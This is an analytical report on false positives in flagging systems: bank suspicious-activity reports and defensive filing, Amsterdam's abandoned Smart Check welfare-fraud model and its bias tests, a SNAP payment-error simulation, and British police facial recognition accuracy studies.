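|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts reviewed by surveyed US banks | About 16 million | 2017 | Bank Policy Institute |
| Reports filed by those banks | Over 640,000 | 2017 | Bank Policy Institute |
| Reports that led investigators to contact the bank | Median of 4%, among banks that kept records | 2017 | Bank Policy Institute |
| Reports filed by all US institutions | 4.8 million | Fiscal 2025 | FinCEN |
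| Reports filed by Italian banks | 53,745 | 2013 | Gara and colleagues |
| Italian bank reports that the intelligence unit rated high-risk | About half | 2012–2013 | Gara and colleagues |
| Reports per bank in 12 European markets | 254 | 2017 | ACAMS |
| Alerts that become reports, industry estimate | 2% to 10% | Undated | Swift |

In the American survey, banks filed one report for every 25 alerts. If the median of 4% applied to all those reports, investigators followed up about 26,000 of them, or one for every 625 alerts.

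The number of suspicious activity reports filed in the United States in 2025 is uncertain. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives 4.1 million for the calendar year, including 2.2 million from banks and credit unions. FinCEN gives 4.8 million for the year to September 2025, but the three-month difference is unlikely to explain a gap of 700,000. European totals are also hard to compare because national rules differ. Dutch firms report "unusual" transactions, a broader category than suspicious ones, and including their reports raises the European average from 254 reports per bank to 545.

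### Where the 95% figure comes from

Articles about money laundering alerts often say that 90% to 95% of them are false positives. *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems* (Furst, 2017), a guest post on a software vendor's website, credits that range to a report by the accounting firm PwC. A university white paper, *Detecting Financial Crimes*, gives the same range.

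Other writers estimate that between 70% and 98% of alerts are false positives. Sudan's *Solving the billion dollar banking problem* gives 95% and mentions a report by a legal journal, while Microsoft gives 95% to 98%. According to FF News, the vendor NetGuardians cites the consultancy McKinsey for a figure above 90%. Swift gives 70% to 95% but warns that the data are hard to collate. Several of these writers work for companies that sell monitoring software, and many are repeating somebody else's estimate, so their agreement is weak evidence.

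The 2017 survey supports the figure better. The banks filed about 4 reports for every 100 alerts they reviewed, so about 96% of alerts led to no report if each report drew on one alert. But a report can draw on several. If the average was two, 8% of alerts contributed to a report and 92% did not. The trade group also has an interest in showing that the rules are burdensome.

The evidence indicates that well over 90% of alerts at large American banks led to no report. The share that were truly false positives is unknown, because even an exact count would measure how often analysts file a report, not how often they find laundering.

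### Why banks report when in doubt

American authorities fine banks for failing to detect and report suspicious activity, but not for reporting a customer who turns out to be innocent. FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal 2025, most of it on TD Bank.

A needless report still takes up bank staff time. Consumer Finance Monitor cites a Bank Policy Institute survey in which a report took an average of 21.4 hours, ten times FinCEN's estimate. But that expense is small next to a large fine. If a report costs a bank $1,000 and it expects to lose $1 million by failing to report a real case, it will report any payment with more than a one in 1,000 chance of being laundering. Including investigators' time and the harm to innocent customers would raise that threshold.

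Defensive filing means reporting mainly to avoid blame. FinCEN complained in 2005 that banks increasingly saw filing reports as the way to avoid scrutiny, whether or not the conduct was suspicious.

### The "crying wolf" model

Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, showed how defensive filing could make reports useless. His model follows a single payment through five steps:

1. The payment is either laundering or legitimate, and laundering is the less likely of the two.
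2. The bank decides whether to pay for monitoring, which gives an imperfect signal of "suspicious" or "not suspicious".
3. The bank decides whether to file a report, which also has a cost. The report can't convey how strong the suspicion is.
4. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, and decides how hard to investigate.
5. If the government proves laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank.

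Suppose 1 in every 100 payments is laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. Monitoring costs $10 per payment and a report costs $1,000. If the bank reports only suspicious payments, investigators find out whether a payment was laundering for 1% of the unreported payments and 74% of the reported ones.

A payment that doesn't look suspicious has a 0.11% chance of being laundering. If the bank doesn't report it, the chance of a fine is 1% of that, or about one in 89,000. Spending $1,000 to avoid that risk makes sense only if the fine is above $89 million. By a similar calculation, monitoring is worthwhile only if the fine is at least $1.3 million.

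| | Very small fine | Fine of $1.3 million to $89 million | Fine above $89 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the bank does | Doesn't monitor | Reports suspicious payments | Reports every payment |
| Reports per 100,000 payments | 0 | 10,800 | 100,000 |
| Share of reports that are laundering | – | 8.3% | 1% |
| Share of laundering prosecuted | 9% | 67% | 9% |

With the largest fines, the bank reports every payment, so investigators can't use the reports to decide where to look. The government prosecutes no more laundering than it would with no reports, and the outcome is worse overall because the bank has also paid for monitoring and 100,000 reports.

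The model also implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. Greater harm makes the government investigate harder, even when the bank hasn't filed a report. The bank is then more likely to be fined for a missed case, so a smaller fine is enough to make it report everything.

Takáts proposes lower fines and a "safe harbour", a period in which banks with a good reporting record can't be fined. He also suggests a fee for each report. In the example, a $1,000 fee would double the cost of a report and raise the upper limit on fines to $178 million. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole, and each bank would still have a reason not to file needless reports.

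The assumption that reports can't express degrees of suspicion matters a lot. If banks could reliably mark their strongest reports, investigators could start with those, and additional weak reports would do less damage. Italian banks already rate each report's risk from 1 to 5.

### Testing the model against the data

Takáts compared his model with American data from 1996 to 2004. Fines rose steeply. Reports from deposit-taking institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined.

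This pattern fits the model but is weak evidence for it. Prosecutors may have changed their priorities after the September 2001 attacks, and there was no comparison group whose fines stayed the same. Takáts also had to assume that the amount of laundering, which nobody can measure well, was roughly constant.

Gara and colleagues followed 736 Italian banks in 2012 and 2013. Supervisors inspected 325 of them. After an inspection, banks filed about 18% more reports than similar uninspected banks. The increase came mainly from inspections that led to a reprimand or other action. If banks had filed the extra reports only to protect themselves, the share of reports that the intelligence unit rated high-risk should have fallen. Gara and colleagues estimated that it rose by 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way.

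That result is evidence against a large loss of quality, but a small one is still possible. The estimate also doesn't give more weight to banks that file more reports. In the unadjusted totals, the high-risk share fell from about 55% before inspections to 47% afterward. Large banks dominate those totals, and the fall may have had other causes, but the totals are closer to what investigators receive.

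After an inspection, the share of reports that banks rated high-risk rose by about 7 percentage points, a larger change than in the intelligence unit's ratings. Gara and colleagues suggest that banks either believed they were finding riskier payments or wanted to look as if they were. If the second explanation is right, letting banks mark their most important reports would help less than it seems, because a worried bank could mark too many.

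dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, reached a less favourable conclusion from Italian data for 2009 to 2012. Italy had just asked banks to use more judgement and rely less on fixed rules. The researchers concluded that false reports probably increased, while missed cases fell. They inferred the fall from a theoretical model, and assumed that the intelligence unit always judged reports correctly.

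The two Italian studies can both be right, because banks may file too many reports overall even if an inspection doesn't make the mix of reports much worse. If missed cases did fall, the extra reports had some value, unlike those in Takáts's extreme case. There is therefore fairly good evidence that banks file defensively, but only weak evidence that this has reduced the number of criminals caught.

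### How useful are the reports?

In the United States, a bank that files a suspicious activity report (SAR) usually "hears nothing more", according to the American Bankers Association. Bloomberg Law's *Making SARs More Effective* says that evaluations of these reports largely concern form, such as clear writing and correctly ticked boxes, rather than whether the reports helped an investigation. Banks also seldom learn about laundering that their software didn't flag, which gives them a selective-labels problem.

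The available measures of the reports' usefulness range from 4% to 91%. The 4% is the median share of reports that led investigators to contact the bank. This probably understates use, because an investigator can read a report without contacting anyone. In a FinCEN survey, 91% of about 1,400 database users said the data were valuable for detecting and deterring crime. The Cato Institute (2026) objects that users will always value more information, and FinCEN warns that low response rates may make the survey less useful.

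The two figures also measure different things, so every user could find the database valuable even if nobody opened 95% of the reports in it.

According to FinCEN, about 20,000 suspicious activity reports, or 0.4% of the year's total, named people under investigation in five FBI programmes in fiscal 2025. Hundreds of other agencies use the database, and some reports will become relevant later, so the full share of reports relevant to an investigation is higher. FinCEN could estimate it by taking a random sample of reports filed five years earlier and tracing whether an investigator opened each one and what happened next.

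### Reports that matter only in combination

The best argument for wide reporting is that a report that is useless alone may be valuable alongside others. A transfer of $6,000 may mean little until a second bank reports the person who received it. In Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*, the head of criminal investigation at the US tax agency calls such filings "essential puzzle pieces".

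A single prosecution can draw on hundreds of reports. The 37 successful prosecutions nominated for FinCEN's annual awards for investigators in fiscal 2025 used 16,172 reports of all kinds, including automatic cash reports, or about 437 per case. These cases were exceptional, but a rule that judged each report separately could have discarded many of the reports they used. FinCEN also pooled 67,540 reports to study the finances of human smuggling, which no single bank could have done.

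Stricter reporting thresholds can make investigators much less likely to find such connections. Suppose two banks each hold half of the evidence and each has a 60% chance of reporting its half. If those chances are independent, investigators receive both halves 36% of the time. If stricter thresholds cut each chance to 30%, investigators receive both only 9% of the time. But more reports also produce more innocent coincidences, because a database with ten times as many reports has about 100 times as many possible pairs.

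The strength of this argument depends on how investigators use the reports. The tax agency's investigators searched bank filings in 94% of their cases in fiscal 2025, but only 11.7% of new investigations began with a filing. They mostly used the database to learn more about people they already suspected. A report of harmless activity takes up little of investigators' time if it sits in a searchable archive, but if somebody has to read it, they have less time for other cases. Banks could therefore send a few strong reports for prompt review and store weaker ones for later searches, if they can reliably label which are which.

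A large archive still reduces the privacy of the people whose records it holds. Officials searched FinCEN's data 63.9 million times in fiscal 2025, and the Cato Institute argues that those searches should have required a warrant.

### Customers who lose their accounts

A report that leads to no investigation can still harm the customer if the bank closes the account. Keeping a customer it has reported exposes the bank to criticism if the suspicion proves right, while closing the account costs it only that customer's business. American law forbids banks to tell customers about a report, so an innocent person may have no chance to correct the mistake. ACAMS quotes an expert who says Swiss firms may end the relationship with a customer they suspect. Doing so could keep the number of reports low without protecting customers.

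The clearest figures on account closures are for American cannabis businesses, which may be legal in their state but remain illegal under federal law. According to The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025), in about 13% of cannabis-related reports the bank said it had ended the relationship. In roughly 80%, the bank's only reason for reporting the customer was that it is a cannabis business.

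The 13% figure can't be applied to other customers, because banks have unusual legal reasons to avoid this industry. But it shows that closures can be counted. If every report recorded whether the bank had closed the account, and independent reviewers checked a sample of those customers, regulators could estimate how many innocent people lose their accounts. Until then, nobody can reliably measure the main harm to customers when setting a threshold.

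### What machine learning has changed

Vendors say machine learning can remove most false alerts. Sanction Scanner, for example, claims a reduction of 70% to 80% in its article *AI Powered Transaction Monitoring*. The company sells this kind of product, and independent evidence would also have to show how many real cases the software missed.

If the banks in the 2017 survey had removed 75% of the alerts that didn't lead to a report, they would have had about 11.5 million fewer alerts, and the share leading to a report would have risen from 4% to 14%. These figures assume that each report came from one alert. At 30 minutes per alert, the low end of Sanction Scanner's estimate for a first review, analysts would have saved nearly 6 million hours.

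A bank can reduce false positives by raising its alert threshold, but it will then miss more criminals. To find out whether software that reduces false positives has the same effect, the bank has to check some of the payments it didn't flag. The usual test is whether an analyst would have filed a report. Software trained on analysts' decisions learns to imitate them, including their habit of reporting weak cases to avoid blame, so a high score on this test is only evidence that it imitates them well.

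Software that writes reports could make defensive filing worse. Richards, an expert quoted by Thomson Reuters, expects AI agents to produce more reports, "not necessarily better and fewer". Takáts's model supports this. If AI cut the cost of a report in the earlier example from $1,000 to $100, the fine at which the bank reports everything would fall from $89 million to $8.9 million. With a $50 million fine, the bank would then report every payment instead of reporting selectively.

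### New rules in 2025 and 2026

National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* describes a rule that FinCEN, an American regulator, proposed in April 2026. The rule would require banks to put more resources into higher-risk customers and fewer into lower-risk ones. FinCEN acknowledges that no bank can detect every illicit payment, and that an effective anti-money-laundering programme need not prevent every minor one.

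Three other banking regulators made matching proposals in April, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), the Federal Reserve would focus on "significant or systemic" failures instead of isolated or technical ones. A bank would then have less to fear from a single missed case, which is close to what Takáts recommended. If FinCEN adopts its rule as proposed, it will take effect 12 months later.

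Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has opened a consultation on its financial crime guide that covers AI, according to a news item on the page of AMLP Forum's *FinCEN publishes review of fiscal year 2022-23*. The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority began work in July 2025, and common rules for banks will apply from July 2027. These should make reporting figures easier to compare between countries, though they won't by themselves show which reports were useful.

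The American proposal also leaves that problem unsolved. Mondaq's *FinCEN's Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't cover the requirements for suspicious activity reports, the use of AI tools or greater openness from investigators about how they use reports. Banks would be freer to concentrate on the highest risks, but they would get little new information about whether they had chosen the right ones.

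## Welfare applications flagged for investigation in Amsterdam

Amsterdam checks welfare applications before paying benefits, because people who are overpaid have to return the money. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to choose which applications its investigators should examine. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those cases. It tested the model for bias, corrected what it found and tried it on live applications in 2023, but abandoned the project that November.

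The city gave its code and results to Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, which published a joint investigation in 2025. The Pulitzer Center also published MIT Technology Review's article, as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

Officials had a recent reason to fear wrongful flags. In 2019 it emerged that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud among parents claiming childcare benefits. Over six years the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Some families fell into poverty, and the government resigned in 2021. According to Amnesty International (2025), a parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that risk profiling had led agencies to suspect certain groups of fraud more often than others.

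### What a flag meant for an applicant

Before Smart Check, a caseworker read each application and sent the suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the person's home, sometimes unannounced. An investigation could also delay the benefit. These burdens make h in the threshold formula much larger than for a mammogram that a radiologist clears in a minute. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, said that more than half of the investigations found no wrongdoing.

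Smart Check made the first selection of applications to investigate, which had been the caseworker's task. The City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch register of algorithms, describes three steps that staff took after an application was flagged. An enforcement officer checked whether the case deserved an investigation, a colleague carried it out, and an employee from another department decided on the benefit.

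The city projected that the model would keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) says the aim was to prevent debt rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible.

### Learning from past investigations

The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features such as postcodes that could stand in for them. It chose a type of model whose scores people can trace back to individual features.

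The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* identifies two weaknesses in the data: staff had labelled more than half of the cases "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, and the label was open to interpretation, as the city admitted. The data also covered only people who had already been chosen for investigation, which created a selective-labels problem.

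### Which errors to equalise

The city wanted the model to treat groups equally, but equal treatment can be measured in several ways. Lighthouse Reports calculated four of these measures for the first version of the model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of harmless applicants flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
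| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants did worse on the last. The city decided to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of unnecessary investigations evenly. It decided against using the share of flags that were wrong because it considered that measure too narrowly concerned with efficiency.

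The chosen measure also has a weakness, because it can be equal for two groups even when harmless people in one are more likely to be flagged. The rates in the table imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants in this data and 60% of the non-Dutch ones were worth investigating, so a smaller share of the non-Dutch group was harmless. If the city had wrongly flagged 13.7% of each group, a harmless non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a harmless Dutch one. No model that produces false positives can equalise all four measures when the share of applicants worth investigating differs between groups.

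### Correcting the first model

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the cases it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before introducing such a system. The caseworkers had the opposite bias to the system's, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

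The city reweighted the training data to correct the model. Suppose 60 of 100 past investigations of non-Western applicants had found a problem. If each of those 60 counts as 0.8 of a case and each of the other 40 as 1.2, both groups total 48, and the model would learn a lower rate of problems for non-Western applicants than the original data showed. The city did the reverse for applicants with a Western nationality.

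Wrongful flags then fell almost equally on Western and non-Western applicants, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked, widened. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the model could still be unfair to smaller groups, such as women with a migration background.

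### The 2023 pilot

The pilot used live applications and ran from April to July 2023 according to the city's register, or between June and August according to Lighthouse Reports. Citing the city's own evaluation, Çapkurt (2025) reports in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* that the model flagged 408 (26%) of the 1,582 applications it scored. Applicants could opt out, but none did. Staff reviewed each flagged case with a six-question checklist, intended partly to stop them from simply agreeing with the model.

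If the pilot lasted four months, the model was flagging people at a rate of about 1,200 a year, or roughly ten for each person the city hoped to keep out of debt collection.

The direction of the bias had also changed.

| Who was wrongly flagged more often | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in testing | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in testing | Roughly equal | Men |
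| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

It is less clear how many of the 408 flags were justified, because the accounts compare their quality with that of the caseworkers' flags and disagree about whether the model did better. Lighthouse Reports found that the chance of a flag being right had barely changed. According to Çapkurt, the city concluded in its evaluation that the model selected cases more effectively than the manual process.

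Both statements could be true if they refer to different measures. Suppose 45% of flags were justified, whether caseworkers or the model raised them. Caseworkers flagging 7% of 1,582 applications would have found about 50 real cases and wrongly flagged 61 people. With the same precision, the model would have found about 184 real cases and wrongly flagged 224 people.

The accounts also disagree about whether a fair comparison was possible. The Pulitzer Center article says a human reviewed the same applications in parallel. Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the caseworkers' selection, so there was nothing to compare the model with. The procedure Çapkurt describes fits the second account better, because staff worked through the checklist after the model had flagged a case and did not select cases independently.

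Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023, after it had cost an estimated €500,000 plus €35,000 for consultants. The city said it could not rule out bias "with certainty". Çapkurt objects that nobody can ever do so, and that the city should have asked how much bias was acceptable. She is vice-chair of a city privacy commission that had approved the project, but her objection is sound, because a standard of zero bias would rule out caseworkers as well.

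### Why the pilot differed from the tests

Lighthouse Reports suggests that the model flagged so many applications because the threshold, a score of 0.56, was too low for a model trained on data in which cases worth investigating were much more common than among actual applications. If about 7% of actual applications were worth investigating, correcting for the base rate turns a score of 0.56 into a probability of only about 9%. This estimate is rough because 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged, and the true share is unknown. But it supports the explanation, and the city could have reduced the number of flags by raising the threshold.

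A low threshold doesn't explain why the bias changed direction, but chance might, at least for men and women. If half of the 408 flags were wrong and equal numbers of men and women applied, the 22% difference would mean that about 112 women and 92 men were wrongly flagged. The 95% confidence interval would run from 6% fewer wrongful flags for women to 58% more, so the true difference could be zero. Even if three-quarters of the flags were wrong, the interval would still barely include zero.

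Detecting a difference of that size reliably would have taken about 5,400 applications under the first assumption. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted another 12 months of testing, which would have been enough to reach that number at the pilot's rate. His team was reluctant to continue while mistakes could affect real applicants. They could have avoided that problem with a silent trial, in which caseworkers chose whom to investigate while experts checked the model's flags as they had in the first test.

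The applicants may also have changed, because the pilot began at least a year after the test applications came in. A correction that balances the errors for one group of applicants can overcorrect for another, especially if the city tested it on the same applications that revealed the bias. The published results can't confirm this. Privacy law prevented the city from releasing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports had only totals for each group and could not compare the applicants' features.

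The first model's bias might also have come from its labels, if the investigators who produced them were too ready to find fault with migrants. The model can't simply have copied the caseworkers' habit of suspecting women and Dutch nationals, because its errors showed the opposite bias.

The same habit could distort the pilot's results, since a flag counted as false only if staff found no problem. Suppose the model flagged 100 Dutch and 100 non-Dutch applicants, and half the applications in each group had no problems. If staff wrongly reported problems in ten of those non-Dutch applications, the records would show 50 false positives among the Dutch and 40 among the others. Staff bias against non-Dutch applicants would thus make the model appear biased against Dutch ones. To test for this, the city could have had a second team judge a sample of the cases without seeing the applicants' nationality.

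The evidence suggests that a badly set threshold caused the extra flags, but it doesn't show what caused the reversed bias.

### The participation council and the caseworkers

Some critics had opposed the project regardless of its error rates. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to drop age and several other variables. In March 2022 it asked the city to stop altogether, because the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights. The City of Amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* praises the council's "valuable input" but does not mention that request.

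The council also argued that the model was "disproportionate", since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, about 47 of the pilot's 1,582 applications would have been fraudulent. Even if the model had caught them all, about 88% of the applications it flagged would have come from people who had committed no fraud. The city was also looking for honest mistakes, because these can leave people in debt too. Whether mistakes justify the same powers of investigation as fraud is a separate question, and a person who has misread a form may need help more than a home visit.

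De Zwart doubted that a government may use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do, so a more accurate model would not have satisfied him. A court in The Hague accepted part of this concern in 2020, when it struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a national system for profiling fraud risk, because the legislation did not fairly balance the public interest against people's private lives. Smart Check was more open than SyRI, whose subjects did not know that the government was processing their data. Çapkurt also thinks Smart Check probably fell outside the European ban on decisions based solely on profiling, because staff could dismiss a flag.

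The model's defenders point out that after stopping it, the city went back to having caseworkers flag applications, although its own analysis had found their selection to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

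Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, replied that its members had always considered the old process discriminatory. Her answer is consistent, but under her view the city has no unbiased way to choose whom to investigate. If it investigated nobody, more people would end up with debts. Investigating everybody would mean visiting every applicant's home again, as the city did until 2007.

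Returning to caseworkers was probably easier on applicants in the short term. Based on the pilot's figures, caseworkers would have flagged about 111 of the 1,582 applicants, roughly 300 fewer than the model did. A higher threshold could have achieved the same reduction, so this is an argument against the pilot's settings, not against every such model. The city deserves stronger criticism for no longer measuring wrongful flags once it stopped using the software.

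De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. A false positive would then usually mean an unnecessary letter.

### Flags that correct payments in the United States

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates another mild use of flags in welfare, in checks on the US Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps poorer households buy food. From October 2027, states will have to pay part of the cost of benefits if their payment errors reach 6% of the total. Both overpayments and underpayments count as errors.

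In the proposed system, a language model compares an applicant's documents with what the caseworker entered. If someone mistyped the wages from a payslip, the system flags that figure, and a reviewer can have it corrected before the state pays. The flag concerns a particular entry, not the applicant's honesty. The system can't detect income that the applicant never reported, because the documents don't show it.

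The simulation compares these flags with a statistical model that ranks households by their risk of an error but doesn't locate the error. The simulation assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors visible in the documents and that 80% of its flags are correct. Checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time. Without a flag, checking one part of a case takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time.

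| Method | Jurisdictions brought below 6%, of 27 |
|---|---|
| AI flags alone | 19 |
| Risk scores alone | 25 |
| Both together | 26 |

Where both methods reached the target, using risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much as combining them with AI flags.

Nobody has shown that an AI system can reach 80% precision on real SNAP files, and Chohlas-Wood calls its reliability an open question. But the method could tolerate many more false positives. Reviewers would spend about 8 minutes per corrected error at 80% precision and 31 minutes (about $21 at the assumed wage) at 20%. Searching without flags would take 200 minutes per error if one in ten parts checked contained an error.

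The simulation also has better data than Amsterdam had. Each month, American states audit a random sample of the households that receive SNAP. The public files leave out households that turned out to be ineligible, but they still show errors that caseworkers never noticed. Amsterdam could have audited a random sample of applications to measure how many cases its staff and its model both missed.

The calculation counts reviewers' time but leaves out any burden on applicants. If staff respond to a doubtful flag by asking for more documents, a false positive could delay money that a household needs for food. Chohlas-Wood recommends that pilots measure those delays alongside payment errors.

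## Facial recognition by British police

British police use facial recognition in two main ways. In live recognition, cameras film people walking through a public place, and software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police want to find. In a retrospective search, the police have a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a shop's security camera, and software looks for similar faces among custody photographs, which officers take after an arrest.

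A passer-by wrongly flagged by a live alert can usually clear it up on the spot by showing who they are. But someone whose photograph is already in the database may not know they have been wrongly matched in a retrospective search until officers arrive to arrest them.

Live facial recognition is unusually precise for a flagging system. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25 (99.5%) were correct, and that the alerts led to 962 arrests. The dispute about live recognition is therefore mostly about how many wanted people the software misses and whether the few false alerts fall mainly on certain groups. Retrospective searches can produce many more false matches, depending on the threshold.

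### How the watchlist's length affects false alerts

The software compares each passing face with every photograph on the watchlist, so a longer list gives each passer-by more chances to be falsely matched. If the chance of a false match with one photograph is q, and matches are independent, the chance of a false alert from N photographs is 1 − (1 − q)^N. When that chance is small, it is close to N × q, so a list ten times as long produces about ten times as many false alerts.

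The most detailed figures come from *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), in which the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, tested the software that Essex Police use. NPL used 2022 footage of 401 actors, extras and police cadets, who each walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff about ten times, and compared their faces with 180,000 custody photographs of other people. At a threshold of 55 out of 100, the software produced seven false alerts in 3,988 walks, or about 1 in 570. NPL divided that rate by 10 to predict 1 in 5,700 for a list of 18,000 photographs, and by 100 to predict 1 in 57,000 for a list of 1,800.

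The last three columns of the table give the expected false alerts for every 100,000 faces.

| Threshold | Listed people recognised | 1,800 photographs | 18,000 photographs | 180,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 94% | 12 | 120 | 1,200 |
| 50 | 92% | 5 | 53 | 530 |
| 55 | 89% | 2 | 18 | 175 |
| 60 | 87% | under 1 | 5 | 50 |

The College of Policing, which writes national guidance, suggests fewer than one false alert per 1,000 faces. At a threshold of 55, a watchlist of 18,000 photographs easily meets that limit but one of 180,000 doesn't, so a force could exceed it just by lengthening its watchlist.

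These rates are based on very little data. The seven false alerts came from three people, and the published averages imply that one Black woman set off five of them in ten walks. Without her, the rate for 18,000 photographs would have been about 1 in 20,000. She presumably looks like somebody in the custody photographs, and if that person were on a real watchlist, officers might stop her every time she went shopping. An average rate doesn't show that a few people would set off false alerts repeatedly while most would never set one off.

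Essex's own records show fewer false alerts than NPL's figures predict. Jennings (2026), in *Equality impact assessment*, reports four false alerts among 2,586,230 faces in 76 deployments. NPL's rate would imply about 58, assuming a list of about 2,300 photographs, which is typical for the force. Ethnic mix probably explains much of the gap, because Black and Asian people made up a much larger share of NPL's volunteers than of a typical British crowd, and none of the white volunteers set off a false alert at 55. Weighting NPL's results to match the ethnic mix in the census for England and Wales reduces the prediction to about ten.

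The number of faces is also uncertain. The Essex Police website lists only 108,000 for the same 76 deployments, although the force had already reported more than 383,000 in 2025. The website also equates a false-alert rate of "less than 0.2%" with one in 57,000, but one in 57,000 is about 0.002%.

### A threshold from another company's software

Essex Police began regular live deployments in August 2024, using software from the Israeli company Corsight. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, the force said it would set the threshold "at 0.6 or above" to keep false-positive rates even across groups. That number came from the National Physical Laboratory's *Equitability study* (2023), which tested another company's software, NEC's NeoFace, used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police.

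Each company's software has its own scale, so the errors at a threshold of 60 on Corsight's can't be inferred from those at 0.6 on NEC's. The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained Essex Police's equality assessment through a freedom of information request. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that experts criticised the assessment in May 2025 for relying entirely on tests of other software. The force had in fact used a threshold of 55 in every deployment. By February 2026, its assessment acknowledged that thresholds must be specific to the software.

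Essex Police commissioned two tests of its live facial recognition system, one from the University of Cambridge and one from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL). Cambridge reported first, and found that the software recognised only 50.7% of the people on the watchlist and was more likely to recognise Black people than others. The force stopped using live recognition after 26 August 2025. NPL's results arrived three months after Cambridge's and were much more favourable. The public learned of the pause in March 2026, when the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published an audit.

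Deployments resumed in April 2026 at the same threshold. The next 22 scanned 353,000 faces and led to 173 alerts and 57 arrests, with no false matches, according to a Corsight announcement reported in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. However, the log on the force's website lists one "incorrect intervention", without explanation, at a deployment with no incorrect alerts.

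### Why the two tests disagreed

If 100 wanted people walked past the cameras, the software would miss 11 of them by NPL's estimate and 49 by Cambridge's.

| | Cambridge | NPL |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 188 actors | 401 actors, extras and police cadets |
| Place | Chelmsford, in Essex | London and Cardiff |
| Video | Live, from police vans on deployment | Recorded in 2022 and processed later |
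| Recognised at threshold 55 | 50.7% | 89.3% |
| Most often recognised | Black participants | Black men |
| Difference between ethnic groups | Statistically significant | Not statistically significant |

NPL's test was easier than ordinary police work. The volunteers were photographed for the watchlist on the same day as the walks, in even light and without glasses, while a photograph on a real watchlist may be years old. The organisers asked the volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera, and all the filming took place on sunny days. Cambridge tested the vans and cameras that Essex Police use.

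Conditions affect recognition, since NPL's results ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another in Piccadilly Circus. But the two studies differ by 39 points, so weather and location alone are unlikely to explain the gap. A further experiment could test whether the age of the photographs is the cause by sending the same actors past the same vans, first with new photographs on the watchlist and then with old ones. Until then, 50.7% is the better guide to how many people Essex will find, because it comes from the force's own equipment and streets.

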